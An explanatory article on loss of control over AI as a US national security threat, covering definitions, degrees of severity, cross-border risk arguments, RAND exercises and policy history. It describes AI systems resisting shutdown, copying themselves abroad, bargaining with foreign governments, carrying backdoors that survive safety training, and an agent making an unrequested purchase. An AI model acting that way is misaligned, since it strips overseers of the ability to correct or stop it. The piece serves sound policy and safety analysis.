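# Loss of control over AI as a threat to US national security

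## What do loss of control and a threat to national security mean?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what it does. Some safety researchers, AI companies and security analysts consider it a threat to US national security. They argue that the country would be in danger whether an American or a Chinese company had built the system.

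*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), traces the worry about losing control of AI to the mathematician Irving J. Good. He predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design still better machines. Good thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 2025, California lawmakers used the phrase "loss of control" in a statute on frontier AI developers, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined it in a bill that would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss of control is.

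Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems rather than program them. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called parameters or weights, until the network performs well on examples or set tasks. A model can have trillions of weights. Engineers can trace the explicit rules of conventional software, but they cannot tell what a model will do by reading its weights, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

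Training takes a lot of compute, the processing power that advanced chips supply. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can alter or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, cannot recall the copies. Through distillation, a second developer can copy a model's abilities without its weights by training a new model on the first one's outputs.

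### Definitions and degrees

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorized constraints that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted results. Under this definition, a system that misbehaves but stops when someone switches it off does not count as a loss of control, however alarming the misbehavior.

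Loss of control can be active or passive, a distinction the IST paper takes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is active when the system undermines human control, intentionally or not, and passive when people stop exercising meaningful oversight, so the definition doesn't require a machine that rebels. An army would lose control passively if it let software choose its targets until no officer could check the choices. According to the IST paper, control is more likely to be lost gradually, as AI models gain influence over economic and social decisions.

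Other definitions vary so much that whether a loss of control has already happened depends a good deal on which one is used. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), the "Loss of Control Playbook" of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no agreed meaning. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers a model that cheats on a test its user wanted done honestly. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that Bengio leads, has a much stricter definition, under which systems must operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Gruetzemacher (2026) adopted that definition for a framework on responding to such incidents. The Hawley–Blumenthal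 bill has the broadest definition of these. It lists several alternative conditions, one of which is simply that a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that ignored a request might qualify.

Stix and colleagues try to settle the matter by grading events on severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios of lost control. Because they used economic damage as a stand-in for both measures, they kept only the 12 scenarios concrete enough for them to estimate that damage. From these they derived three degrees of loss of control.

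Deviation, the mildest kind, causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to stop. In one real case, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it also made the purchase. Stix and colleagues do not regard deviation as loss of control, partly because they fear that raising the alarm over small failures would discredit the concept. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually pull the systems offline, though the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Strict loss of control is total and permanent. Human extinction is the clearest example, since nobody would be left to regain control. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

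Deviation becomes bounded loss of control when losses reach about $1.4 billion. In a 2011 risk assessment, the Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and Apollo adjusted that figure for inflation. The threshold is best treated as a convention, because none of Apollo's 12 scenarios falls near it; the least costly is around $30 billion.

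A more serious weakness is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show cases where one is high and the other low. Suppose a model copies itself onto servers abroad and then does nothing for a month. It has caused no damage, so the dollar estimate makes this a deviation. Yet if nobody can find the copy or shut it down, its developers have lost control in both the ordinary sense and IST's. IST's test seems better for security planning, because by the time losses exceed a billion dollars, the easiest chances to intervene have probably passed. Stix and colleagues partly concede this when they call loss of control a "creeping problem" whose start may be hard to identify and allow that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

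### Misuse, theft, sabotage and unreliability

Misuse occurs when people direct an AI system to cause harm and it does so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, distinguished misuse from loss of control in 2025, in remarks quoted by IST. He was more worried about a hostile actor obtaining very powerful AI first than about loss of control, though he called the latter "a very grave concern if it came to pass". Misuse can still lead to loss of control, for instance if someone deliberately releases a system that nobody, including that person, can then stop.

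Stealing a model's weights gives the thief control of a copy, which is different from nobody having control. But Stix and colleagues found US defense documents that use "loss of control" to mean that an adversary has gained command of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, and others that use it to mean that information has gone missing or fallen into the wrong hands. A defense official who meets the phrase in a briefing may well think of a spy. Self-exfiltration resembles theft but involves no thief. As CNAS describes it, a model copies itself to outside systems and becomes able to run there, and its operators lose most of their ability to modify it or shut it down.

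Sabotage is harder to distinguish from misalignment, the danger that concerns safety researchers, in which an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers intended. CNAS discusses sabotage as adversarial compromise, in which an enemy tampers with a model, for example by planting a hidden behavior that a chosen trigger sets off. A compromised model and a misaligned one may behave alike, and many of the same tools help to detect and contain both. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior persisted through further safety training. The experiment is evidence about how well such a flaw can survive, but it provides little evidence about how often one arises unprompted, because the researchers planted this one themselves.

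Even simple AI systems can develop misaligned aims without anyone intending it. In one experiment, developers trained an agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand edge, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. CNAS stresses that such misalignment can emerge "without any adversary involved" and may grow worse as systems become more capable. Guarding the weights and vetting staff would hinder a saboteur, but would not have corrected what the agent learned.

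A system can fail through ordinary unreliability, without an enemy's interference or a wrong aim. In 1991 a software error in the timing system of a Patriot missile battery let a Scud missile through at Dhahran, killing 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three. Engineers have since put decades of work into testing such systems, with reasonable success for conventional software. A system that fails because it is not good enough also gets better as its capabilities improve. A misaligned system can instead get worse. CNAS observes that if a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, greater capability may only make it better at finding them.

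Even so, misalignment can cause loss of control but is not the same thing. Loss of control means that nobody can stop what is happening, whatever began it. Developers may catch a misaligned model and correct it before that happens. Stix and colleagues also argue that a plain malfunction could set off a loss of control in a future system with enough access and authority.

### A danger without an enemy

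American security agencies do much of their work on the assumption that somebody intends harm. IST encountered this assumption when it set out to adapt the intelligence agencies' warning methods to AI. The US military defines an indicator as an item of information that reflects "the intention or capability of an adversary". But when an AI system escapes its developers' control, there may be no adversary, and the organization that most needs watching may be an American company.

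The same assumption underlies Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026. The order names external threats to information systems, theft of intellectual property by adversaries, and criminals who use AI to break into computers, but it does not mention loss of control. Its section on crime is aimed at anyone who "utilizes" AI for a break-in, and it is not obvious whom prosecutors would charge if an AI agent broke in without anyone's instruction.

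The misfit is only partial, however. The 2011 homeland security assessment covers natural disasters and technological hazards alongside hostile acts, and emergency planners prepare for harms that no one intends. Unlike a natural disaster, a misaligned system may appear safe in testing and may counteract attempts to correct it, which makes it in some ways like an opponent. CNAS therefore recommends exercises in which a team plays the part of a model working against its operators and looks for ways past the safeguards. Loss of control calls for some methods from emergency planning and some from counterintelligence, and does not fit fully within either field.

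Calling a risk a national security matter changes who deals with it. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service, decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", informed by a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, though the order may not be read as requiring a license. In October Trump put his Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body, evaluates frontier models for security risks, and CNAS wants it to evaluate alignment too. Officials with clearances can use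 intelligence that a civilian regulator would never see, but independent researchers cannot check the classified benchmark.

The national security label also gives the government access to budgets and legal powers. The annual defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and required the intelligence agencies to set testing standards before they buy any. CNAS looks to defense and intelligence research agencies, among others, to fund alignment research that companies neglect. Export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, are another of these legal powers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to tighten them through the year-end defense bill.

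Judgments about national security do not always favor caution. The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### Two meanings of "super intelligence"

Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, a concept that succeeded Good's ultraintelligent machine. Since September 29, 2026, the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence in general, and Executive Order 14434 directs federal agencies to do the same in their official documents. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the new term keeps the old statutory meaning for now. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces as *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or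 decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition is broad enough to cover a spam filter. It also assumes that humans define the system's objectives, an assumption that misalignment puts in doubt.

The order does not change any statute, but it gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. For now, people in Washington use the term in both senses. Six days before Trump signed the order, Roll Call reported in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to outlaw superintelligence, by which they meant one type of AI. As the administration uses the term, a ban on super intelligence would cover all AI. Spelling is a fair guide to which sense is meant, since researchers usually write "superintelligence" and the administration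 writes "super intelligence."

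## Why would a loss of control in any country endanger the United States?

The shared-vulnerability argument holds that a loss of control anywhere endangers the United States, whoever built the system. It runs in four steps:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system could escape its developer's power to stop it.
2. The harm would cross borders through computer networks, copies of the model, markets or pathogens.
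3. The United States could not reliably shield itself afterwards.
4. The United States therefore has a security interest in safety at every frontier laboratory, its own included.

A Chinese company that lost control of a model would be a victim too, and China has the same reason to care about safety at American laboratories.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman, of the think tank Convergence Analysis and the University of Oxford, take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They start from the belief, held by supporters of a race to superintelligence, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage over every other military. If so, a superintelligence that nobody controlled could overwhelm every country, including the one that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that only a sudden jump in ability would give such an advantage, since rivals could match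 slow progress or interfere with it. A sudden jump would also leave engineers little time to replace control methods that might no longer work.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats misalignment as a real danger, citing deceptive behavior in current systems and a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. It also says that no country gains when a rival loses control of superintelligence. Each country therefore has a reason to share its safety methods with rivals. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

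In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang attribute the danger to competition between states. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. When several powers take that gamble, they write, it amounts to "global Russian roulette". Their proposed remedy relies on rivals deterring one another with the threat of sabotage.

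Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the fewest facts, but it applies only to an AI system that could defeat armies. It gives no reason to worry about what Apollo Research calls bounded loss of control, which is damaging but recoverable. Rendall and colleagues have to show that misalignment is likely enough to matter. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on a forecast of how leaders would behave under pressure, which is plausible but hard to test in advance.

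### Escaping the developer

The premise depends heavily on what "sufficiently capable" means. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists nine capabilities that the International AI Safety Report associates with loss of control, including scheming, persuasion, offensive cyber skills, AI development, and the ability to replicate and adapt without help. The list sets no threshold for any of them. Without one, the premise risks being true by definition, because any system that escaped control would evidently have been capable enough.

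According to Rendall and colleagues, the common assumption that someone would simply unplug a superintelligent system is a fallacy. Such a system would have a strong incentive to prevent a shutdown, which would defeat almost any aim it might have. It could send copies of itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They also cite a suggestion by Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, that a system could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments that have little to lose, with a promise to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted the offer could shut the system down but would not want to.

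The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can reason usefully about such a machine. In an essay in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he asks how anyone can constructively define something that, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly conceive of viruses, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

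That reply is sound, but it also means that nobody can say how probable an escape is. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who thought that nobody could be very sure that power-seeking AI seriously threatens human survival, or very sure that it doesn't threaten it at all. The premise still holds, because it is only that a system could escape. But how much a government should spend on preventing an escape does depend on how probable one is.

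A less capable system might escape control but be too weak to do lasting harm. Skeptics of rapid AI-driven growth point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, and the same delays would slow a system that needed factories or weapons. But a weak system could become more capable. If it can do AI research, it might improve itself, and if its weights have leaked, other people might improve it.

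### Cutting off the compute

An escaped system also needs somewhere to run. A model with a trillion weights fills about a terabyte even at one byte per weight, several times what a single top-end AI chip holds in memory. Its copies would need well-equipped data centers and could not hide on home computers the way viruses do. Data center owners can check who is using their chips and switch them off. This is the best objection to the idea that an AI system could spread everywhere at once, and Rendall and colleagues' comparison with computer viruses does not address it.

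The objection may weaken over time. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, and distillation already transfers some of a large model's abilities to smaller ones. A more immediate problem is that the people able to cut the power must know that they should and be willing to do it. If copies were running in Chinese data centers, American officials could ask the Chinese government to shut them down but could not order it to. So even if cutting off compute could stop an escaped system, the United States would depend on other governments to do it.

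### Crossing borders

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) lists disrupted energy supplies, paralyzed transport and the failure of the global financial system as examples of crises that AI could set off across borders. Markets are probably the surest channel, because harm can spread through them without the system having to plan it. If an AI system shut down Chinese ports for a month, American importers would suffer even if none of its code reached the United States. Harm would spread through computer networks only if the system, or someone using it, attacked targets abroad. Pathogens cross borders most easily, but someone has to make them first. An AI system acting alone would need laboratory equipment that it could operate, or people it could hire, deceive or persuade.

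Even so, a loss of control might do most of its damage in the country where it began. An escaped system would start with access to its developer's networks, then reach the companies that had connected it to their own machinery. For a Chinese model, many of those would be Chinese banks, factories and utilities. Distance offers less protection against open-weight models, since American companies may be running a flawed one before anyone notices the flaw.

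Rendall and colleagues claim that no state gains from a rival's failure to control superintelligence. The claim is weaker for bounded losses of control. If a Chinese system short of superintelligence wrecked its developer's data centers and went no further, some people in Washington might be quietly pleased. But no state would gain from a strict loss of control, which is total and permanent. Katzke and Futerman quote the scholar Nathan Sears, who observes that states cannot exist unless humanity survives.

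A loss of control could also endanger the United States if officials blamed the wrong party for it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organization RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time. The participants played senior officials advising the president. They learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, that similar attacks had occurred worldwide, and that nobody knew who was responsible.

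If China was responsible for the incident, the players said, they would regard it as an act of war and respond to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. They saw that they could hardly act against China and also get its cooperation. A system too weak to do lasting harm by itself might therefore still bring two nuclear powers into conflict.

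### Shielding the country

In the exercise's second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through networks worldwide and had begun to take over factories. Many judged that existing American capabilities would not be enough and that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down machinery at risk. It would have to work with the companies that make and run these systems, some of them abroad.

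The participants' judgment deserves some weight, but the exercise has limits as evidence. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The organizers also wrote the agents' worldwide spread into the script, so Smith and colleagues can report how unprepared the players felt, but their exercise is not evidence that AI agents could spread that far.

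In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) also assumes that a rogue system has spread or soon will spread around the world, and that it threatens the survival of the US government. He then considers three measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that their electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics below. Vermeer estimates that each burst would produce strong effects over roughly 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. A windowless building with metal siding would still cut the field inside it tenfold, and many data centers may have comparable protection. The detonations would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

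Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but the network has too many redundant routes for a shutdown to be fully effective, and essential services would fail too. The remaining option is to release specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue one. Vermeer considers this speculative, and these programs might also escape control. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has already spread.

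Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centers or splitting networks into isolated segments, although he thinks they would probably be critical to any overall strategy. His findings therefore do not answer the objection about compute. Local measures would be most useful in the first hours or days, before copies were running in many countries.

Others are more hopeful about defense. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a different RAND paper, which expresses optimism about designing "practical safeguards" for American infrastructure that would hold even against superintelligence. Safeguards that strong would also protect the country from a hostile state or terrorist group that commanded a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon thinks countermeasures could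 keep nuclear deterrents safe in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

The United States currently has no reliable defense against an uncontrolled AI, but that could change. The RAND players wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, which engineers know how to build. These could make the country much safer from a moderately capable system. It is much harder to know whether they would stop a superintelligence, because nobody can test them against one beforehand.

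### Reactor accidents and laboratory leaks

Governments have dealt with accidents that cross borders before. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, fallout spread over much of Europe, and workers at a Swedish power plant detected it before the Soviet government announced the accident. In the 1990s, Western governments helped pay for safety improvements at Soviet-designed reactors because an accident at one of them could harm their own citizens. According to the shared-vulnerability argument, the same reasoning applies to AI laboratories.

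The physical comparison is weaker. Fallout thins with distance and decays with time, and the worst contamination from Chernobyl stayed within a few hundred kilometers. A reactor cannot copy itself to another country, as an AI system might. Engineers also understand how reactors fail and can estimate the risk from decades of operating records, while developers of frontier AI have neither that understanding nor such records.

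A pathogen that leaks from a laboratory can copy itself and spread. In 1977 an influenza strain almost identical to strains from about 1950 appeared in China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. Many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. When SARS escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, however, health officials traced and isolated the people who had been exposed, and the outbreak ended after nine cases and one death. People can keep a leak from becoming a pandemic if they notice it early and act on it.

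Comparing AI to a virus exaggerates how easily a large model would spread, because the model needs expensive chips, while a virus can reproduce wherever there are people to infect. But the comparison also makes containment look too easy, because a capable AI system, unlike a virus, might study the officials tracing it and change its plans.

### American and Chinese risks combined

To see what the argument implies for priorities, suppose that in any year there is a 2 percent chance that an American laboratory loses control of an AI system in a way that gravely harms the United States, and a 1 percent chance that a Chinese laboratory does. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event in a year is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or 2.98 percent.

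| Invented case | American risk | Chinese risk | Combined yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 1% | 2.98% |
| Half the Chinese risk | 2% | 0.5% | 2.49% |
| Half the American risk | 1% | 1% | 1.99% |
| No Chinese risk | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| No American risk | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Halving the American risk lowers the total by about twice as much as halving the Chinese risk. With these figures, improving safety at home helps more than improving it in China because the riskier work happens at home, though the opposite would be true if the figures were reversed. A reader who thinks a loss of control in China would do most of its damage there can use a smaller figure for the Chinese risk, which makes safety at home matter even more. Washington can also regulate American companies directly.

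Even perfect safety at home would leave the risk from other countries. A remaining risk of 1 percent a year would add up to 9.6 percent over ten years, compared with 26 percent if nothing changed. Countries other than China matter too. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 research programs in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Several of the groups running them dismissed safety concerns.

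If each of those 72 programs carried an independent yearly risk of 0.1 percent, again an invented figure, the combined risk would be about 7 percent a year. Most of them probably never had the compute for a frontier system, so the real risk must be smaller. Still, the calculation shows why Rendall and colleagues worry that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem they call the "unilateralist's curse".

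A government can accept the whole shared-vulnerability argument and still decide that another danger is greater. Katzke and Futerman describe a hypothetical case in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If American leaders think Chinese dominance would be as bad as a loss of control, they will build the system despite the danger to humanity.

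Losses of control in different countries are probably not independent, because AI laboratories copy one another. They read the same research, distill each other's models and build on the same open-weight ones, and thieves may take model weights from one country to another. If a Chinese company adopts an American training method that has a hidden flaw, both countries' systems may fail for the same reason, perhaps in the same week.

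Suppose the annual risks stay at 2 percent for American laboratories and 1 percent for Chinese ones, but Chinese laboratories lose control only in years when American ones do. The chance of at least one loss of control in a year falls from 2.98 to 2 percent, but the chance of one in both countries rises from 0.02 to 1 percent. Each government would then be dealing with its own emergency when the other needed its help.

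Because of copying, one country's choices also change the other's risk. If American researchers found a technique that halved the risk and Chinese laboratories adopted it too, the combined risk would fall to about 1.5 percent, compared with 1.99 percent if only the Americans used it. Rendall and colleagues think other states would probably adopt a solution to misalignment once one state had found and shared it. But abilities can spread without the safeguards, since a company that distills a rival's model does not acquire the rival's monitoring or security. Competition also links the risks. If American laboratories halved their risk by slowing down, and Chinese ones doubled theirs by hurrying to overtake them, the total would be back at 2.98 percent.

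## Who recast this risk as a matter of national security, and why?

Early attempts to interest Washington in this danger focused more on AI accidents than on loss of control. In April 2022, the CNAS commentary *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* urged the two countries to reduce the "existential threats posed by AI accidents", which it presented as a danger to both. But about nine in ten American adults then regarded China as a competitor or an enemy, and calls to cooperate with it on shared problems were routinely ignored.

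### From accidents in China to loss of control

A year later, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, two CNAS researchers, argued that the danger lay mainly in China. Their Foreign Affairs article, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), opens with Chernobyl, where officials made a reactor accident worse by mishandling it. They expected Beijing to handle an AI accident just as badly. The Chinese government had covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, and the virus went on to kill 774 people worldwide. Drexel and Kelley argued that because censors suppress news of accidents, Chinese citizens seldom learn enough to demand reform, and so they remain optimistic about new technology. In 2022, nearly four in five people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

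Drexel and Kelley were concerned about accidents such as trading programs crashing a market or a cyberattack spreading far beyond its target. They set aside the fear of superhuman AI, so their article is barely about loss of control. It is still relevant because officials who hide an accident would also delay the warning that other countries need. They wanted the United States to monitor AI laboratories abroad, as it has monitored Chinese biological laboratories and reactors. In an interview with Joe Webster, editor of the newsletter China-Russia Report, Drexel also supported limits on China's access to advanced chips.

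In late 2022, the State Department commissioned a plan from Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes as a four-person firm set up to write such reports and brief officials on AI safety. The plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), drew on consultations with more than 200 people and named two catastrophic risks to national security, weaponization and loss of control. Loss of control meant that a future system might become so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

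Harris and colleagues did not mention China in their executive summary. They put much of the blame on competition among frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose leaders acknowledged the dangers but hurried on anyway. Their plan called for export controls, a new federal agency with the power to license AI development, criminal liability, and an international body to check that countries were keeping to agreed safeguards. As an example, they proposed rules under which anyone starting from scratch would need 18 months to train a model equal to GPT-4, then among the best available. The State Department did not endorse any of this, and the title page carries a disclaimer saying so.

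In June 2024, Drexel and Caleb Withers published *Catalyzing Crisis* with CNAS. The report lists loss of control as one of 22 safety issues, alongside problems such as operators trusting a machine too much. Drexel and Withers thought the most underappreciated point was the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China, for much the same reasons that Drexel and Kelley had given. They also distinguished catastrophes, which a state can eventually manage, from existential risks, which would overwhelm every state. They left existential risks, which would include a strict loss of control, largely to others.

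### The race for artificial general intelligence

That same month Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon and thought the US government would take control of its development by 2028. He wanted the United States to build AGI before China, because "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first". But he also wrote that controlling AI systems much smarter than people was an unsolved problem and that "failure could easily be catastrophic".

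In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Mark Brakel (2024), policy director of the AI safety organization Future of Life Institute, also took the American national interest as his test, but used Aschenbrenner's admission to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that an arms race makes sense only if somebody can win it. If the winner might lose control of its own system, and that system might kill everyone, Americans included, cooperation serves the United States better. He added that even readers who find that risk acceptable should expect China or Russia to strike first rather than let a rival gain a decisive military advantage. Brakel also thought that advocates of caution were gaining ground in Beijing. President Xi had written to praise Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist who had warned about reckless AI development.

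Other safety advocates adopted the language of the race. Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) compares a misaligned system to a missile that explodes on its launch pad. The group, which lobbied for mandatory outside evaluations of the most advanced models, presented safety as something the United States needs in order to win. This pitch appeals to an official who cares mostly about China, but it gives up the shared-vulnerability argument's claim that it would matter a great deal if China got to misaligned AI first. The group wrote that this would not matter, because such a system weakens whoever builds it.

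In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The quoted recommendation does not include a condition that anyone be able to control the technology.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND were more careful in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, published in February 2025. They listed sudden "wonder weapons", shifts in the balance of power, amateurs getting help to build weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities that act on their own, and general instability. This list placed loss of control among the familiar concerns of defense planners. They also warned that work on one problem can undermine work on another. That is a fair objection to the commission's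 plan, because rushing to build a wonder weapon could produce a system that nobody controls. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless cites Mitre and Predd among those who compare AGI to nuclear technology and warn of an arms race with China.

By then the White House wanted fewer restraints on AI companies. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) seems to take its title from a speech by Vice President JD Vance, who had warned against "paralyzing" the technology through excessive regulation. The report lists "potential loss of control" after automated cyberattacks and biological weapons. CNAS argued that progress requires good risk management, because a disaster could set American AI back by decades, as the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had done to nuclear power. The executive summary recommends working with "adversaries" on how to respond to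 incidents, but doesn't name China.

### Stated and suspected motives

CNAS concentrates on catastrophes because Drexel and Withers thought they were less speculative and closer in time than existential risks, which experts argued about bitterly. Many catastrophes were also variants of dangers that the government already ranked as high priorities, such as biological attack and nuclear escalation, so a defense official could take an interest in them without a new theory of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had a similar aim, and complained that people in AI policy often treat loss of control as close to science fiction.

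Some advocates probably also wanted to reach officials who distrust the word "safety", though this is an inference. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of the body now called CAISI. Anyone hoping to influence those offices had a reason to change vocabulary too. This motive can't be the whole explanation, because the Gladstone plan and the Center for AI Policy's article both appeared while President Biden was in office.

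Security language can also bring in money. The Gladstone plan asked the government to fund alignment research directly, and CNAS asked Congress to fund CAISI adequately. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. (It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) The volume from Perry World House and RAND says that RAND initiated its work on the geopolitics of AGI independently and paid for it with operating income and philanthropic gifts. Open Philanthropy was concerned about global catastrophes, so it would naturally have supported people who already shared that concern. The grants help explain how the argument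 got a hearing in Washington, but they are weak evidence that anyone was paid to believe it.

Transformer makes a stronger case against the companies. It reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner founded a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centers.

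These examples concern the race with China. A company that wants fewer rules gains little by telling officials that its product may escape human control. The kind of licensing Gladstone proposed would restrict the largest laboratories, although established firms sometimes welcome licensing because it keeps competitors out. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* makes the related charge that treating AGI as a security matter lets private companies shape policy to entrench their own control.

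Many of these people probably do mean what they say. According to VentureBeat, work on the Gladstone plan began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. Mark Beall, who co-wrote it with two others, was still making the case in 2026. Transformer itself acknowledges that some who promote the race narrative are true believers. Their motives, whether sincere or self-interested, do not settle whether the danger is real.

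### Objections to the framing

Scholars of international relations call this process securitization. In the theory developed by Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, an issue becomes a security matter when someone presents it as a threat to survival and persuades an audience to accept emergency measures. Somebody has to decide whether the threat from AI is a system that nobody controls or, for example, China. An audience persuaded that uncontrolled AI is a threat may respond to the threat from China instead.

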